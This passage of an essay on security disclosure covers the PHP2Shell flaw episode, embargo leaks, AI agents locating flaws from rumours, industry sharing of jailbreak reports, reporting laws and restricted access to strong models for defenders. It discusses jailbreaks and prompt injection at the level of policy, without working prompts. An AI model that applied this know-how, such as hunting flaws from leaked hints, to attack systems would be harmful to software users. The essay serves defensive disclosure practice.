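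Security companies also used "exploitation" to mean different things. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), security researcher Marcus Hutchins said that some companies meant skilled attackers breaking into chosen targets, while others were counting mass attempts with code that did not work. Hutchins had seen evidence only of the failed attempts. Sophos withdrew a report of successful exploitation, and Unit 42 later withdrew its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

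Amazon's record is therefore reasonable evidence that somebody was interested in the flaws before the leak, but weak evidence that anyone had a working attack. It is still sensible for a company checking its old logs to go back to at least 17 October, as Amazon recommends, because checking a few more days takes little extra work.

### Whether the alarm was justified

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by late that day. Yet by 22 October the company behind Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress, had not confirmed any break-ins on the more than 5 million websites it protects.

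The flaws were harder to exploit than the first warnings suggested. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses, which made much of the public attack code fail outside laboratories. But VulnCheck developed a way round this protection within two days of the patches, though by then its researchers had seen no other public or commercial exploit that could do the same.

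Clear evidence of successful attacks came the following week. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that Adel Karimi of Perplexity had deliberately made easier to exploit. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in a campaign across four countries and breached a network linked to the US government.

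In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The predicted immediate mass break-ins did not happen, partly because the alarm led many organisations to patch, block the attacks or take their sites offline. An organisation with an exposed firewall had good reason to hurry, while one that could filter the attacks had more time to test the patch. Testing was worthwhile because PHP patches may have caused the National Security Agency's outage in November.

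### How rumours weaken embargoes

Embargoes once worked fairly well even if outsiders knew that something was wrong, because working out the details of a flaw took skill and time. In August 2026, the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that AI agents could locate a flaw from just a rumour of it.

A rumour about a flaw can save an attacker most of the cost of finding it. Suppose that one of 1,000 widely used programs has a serious flaw, and that searching each program with AI agents costs $5,000. An attacker who searches them in random order will spend about $2.5 million on average to find it. If a rumour names the program, the cost falls to $5,000. If the rumour also mentions memory handling, the cost falls further.

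PHP2Shell suggests that attackers need more than hints about a flaw to exploit it. Rumours and the details in Calif's video circulated for almost a day before the patches came out, but the Foundation found no working exploit in the code people shared on the evening of 20 October. Agents may be able to locate a flaw quickly but still need days to exploit it reliably on ordinary servers. That delay helps defenders only if they can finish and distribute the patch in the meantime.

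Wider embargoes are also more likely to leak. If 50 organisations know a secret and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With ten organisations, it is about 10%. But a distributor left out of the embargo will start preparing its update only on the day of release, so its customers will be exposed for longer. A maintainer might reasonably include the few distributors that serve the most users and tell the others much closer to the release.

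Embargoes will also have to be shorter, and maintainers need to be able to end them at any time. The PHP developers had to keep working on packaging for most of a day after the leak. Finishing the packages before sharing the patch widely would have helped. Avoiding advance notices that name the affected program would also have helped, since AI agents may now be able to work from the notice alone.

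### Sharing reports about AI flaws

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This could help considerably with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because a company warned by another member can start building a defence before attackers target its own models. But the agreement leaves out many developers, including the Chinese companies behind many of the leading downloadable models. The sharing is confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether it has helped defences catch up faster.

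Independent researchers often have no obvious place to send their findings. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks and directs people to separate channels. This is understandable because a catalogue of software flaws works best when each entry has a version that fixes it. However, a researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models may have to contact each company separately, under different rules.

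*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre that passes reports to every affected developer. The centre could save a lot of time at the notice stage, but it would hold many working attacks, which would make it a tempting target. It would also need staff to sort the reports. Between 1 July and 21 October 2026, for example, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

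### Reporting duties in the EU and China

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The law mostly helps with attacks that a company would otherwise have kept secret. It does little about flaws like the one PHP's developers noticed in 2024, which nobody was known to be exploiting.

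China's rules, in force since September 2021, go further. Makers must report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, whether or not anyone has exploited them, and researchers may not pass unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. According to *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, the ministry shares these flaw reports with bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence service.

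A reporting duty can give a government details of unpatched flaws. The EU's law carries less of this risk because it covers only flaws that some attacker already knows about. Even so, security experts warned while it was being drafted that a collection of such details would attract spies and criminals. Authorities could reduce the danger by asking for little technical detail until a patch exists, since they don't need a working exploit to warn potential victims.

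### Early access to strong models

AI companies can also keep a capable model from the public while defenders use it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source organisations access to a preview of Claude Mythos so they could find and fix flaws. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI similarly limits its most capable model for security work to verified defenders.

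Unlike an embargo, this approach does not depend on keeping a particular flaw secret, so a rumour can't undo it. Its value depends on how much better the restricted model is than the models attackers can use. On a test of reproducing known flaws, OpenAI's restricted model scored 85.6% and the standard GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Such a small difference would give defenders little advantage. However, the test does not measure how well the models find new flaws, and the standard model may refuse requests that the restricted one accepts.

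The head start is also temporary, and some defenders can benefit more from it than others. Big companies with their own security teams can use early access immediately. A small volunteer project may need a programme like Patch the Planet to check the findings and help write patches. Without that help, early access will mainly give the project a longer list of problems.

### When secrecy helps each side

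Suppose a maker needs 30 days to fix a flaw that no attacker knows about yet. If the maker publishes the flaw at once, attackers can start work on it while most users have no patch. If the maker says nothing, users are in danger only if someone else finds it. The chance of that within 30 days is about 2% at a rediscovery rate of 20% a year, and about 6% at a rate of 50%. At either rate, a short period of secrecy is better for defenders unless users can easily protect themselves without the patch.

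If the maker puts off the work for two years because the flaw is secret, the chance of rediscovery rises to 36% at the lower rate and 75% at the higher one. Secrecy is then more useful to attackers, because whoever finds the flaw can use it against people who have had no warning. A fixed publication deadline prevents this. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives makers 90 days. PHP's developers needed 71 days once they treated the problem as urgent.

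The case for secrecy is also weaker when attackers already have the technique. Victims who keep quiet about an attack then protect only the attacker, and even a partial warning can help others block it or search their logs for it. The case also weakens once a convincing rumour names the vulnerable program, because its maker can no longer assume that attackers will need months to find the flaw.

Prompt injection has no complete fix, so waiting for one before publishing would keep developers uninformed indefinitely. They need to know how the technique works to restrict what their assistants can do, but they rarely need a prompt that works against a particular company's product. Publishing the general method and sharing working examples only with the affected developers gives defenders most of the benefit, although capable AI agents will make it easier for attackers to work out the missing details.
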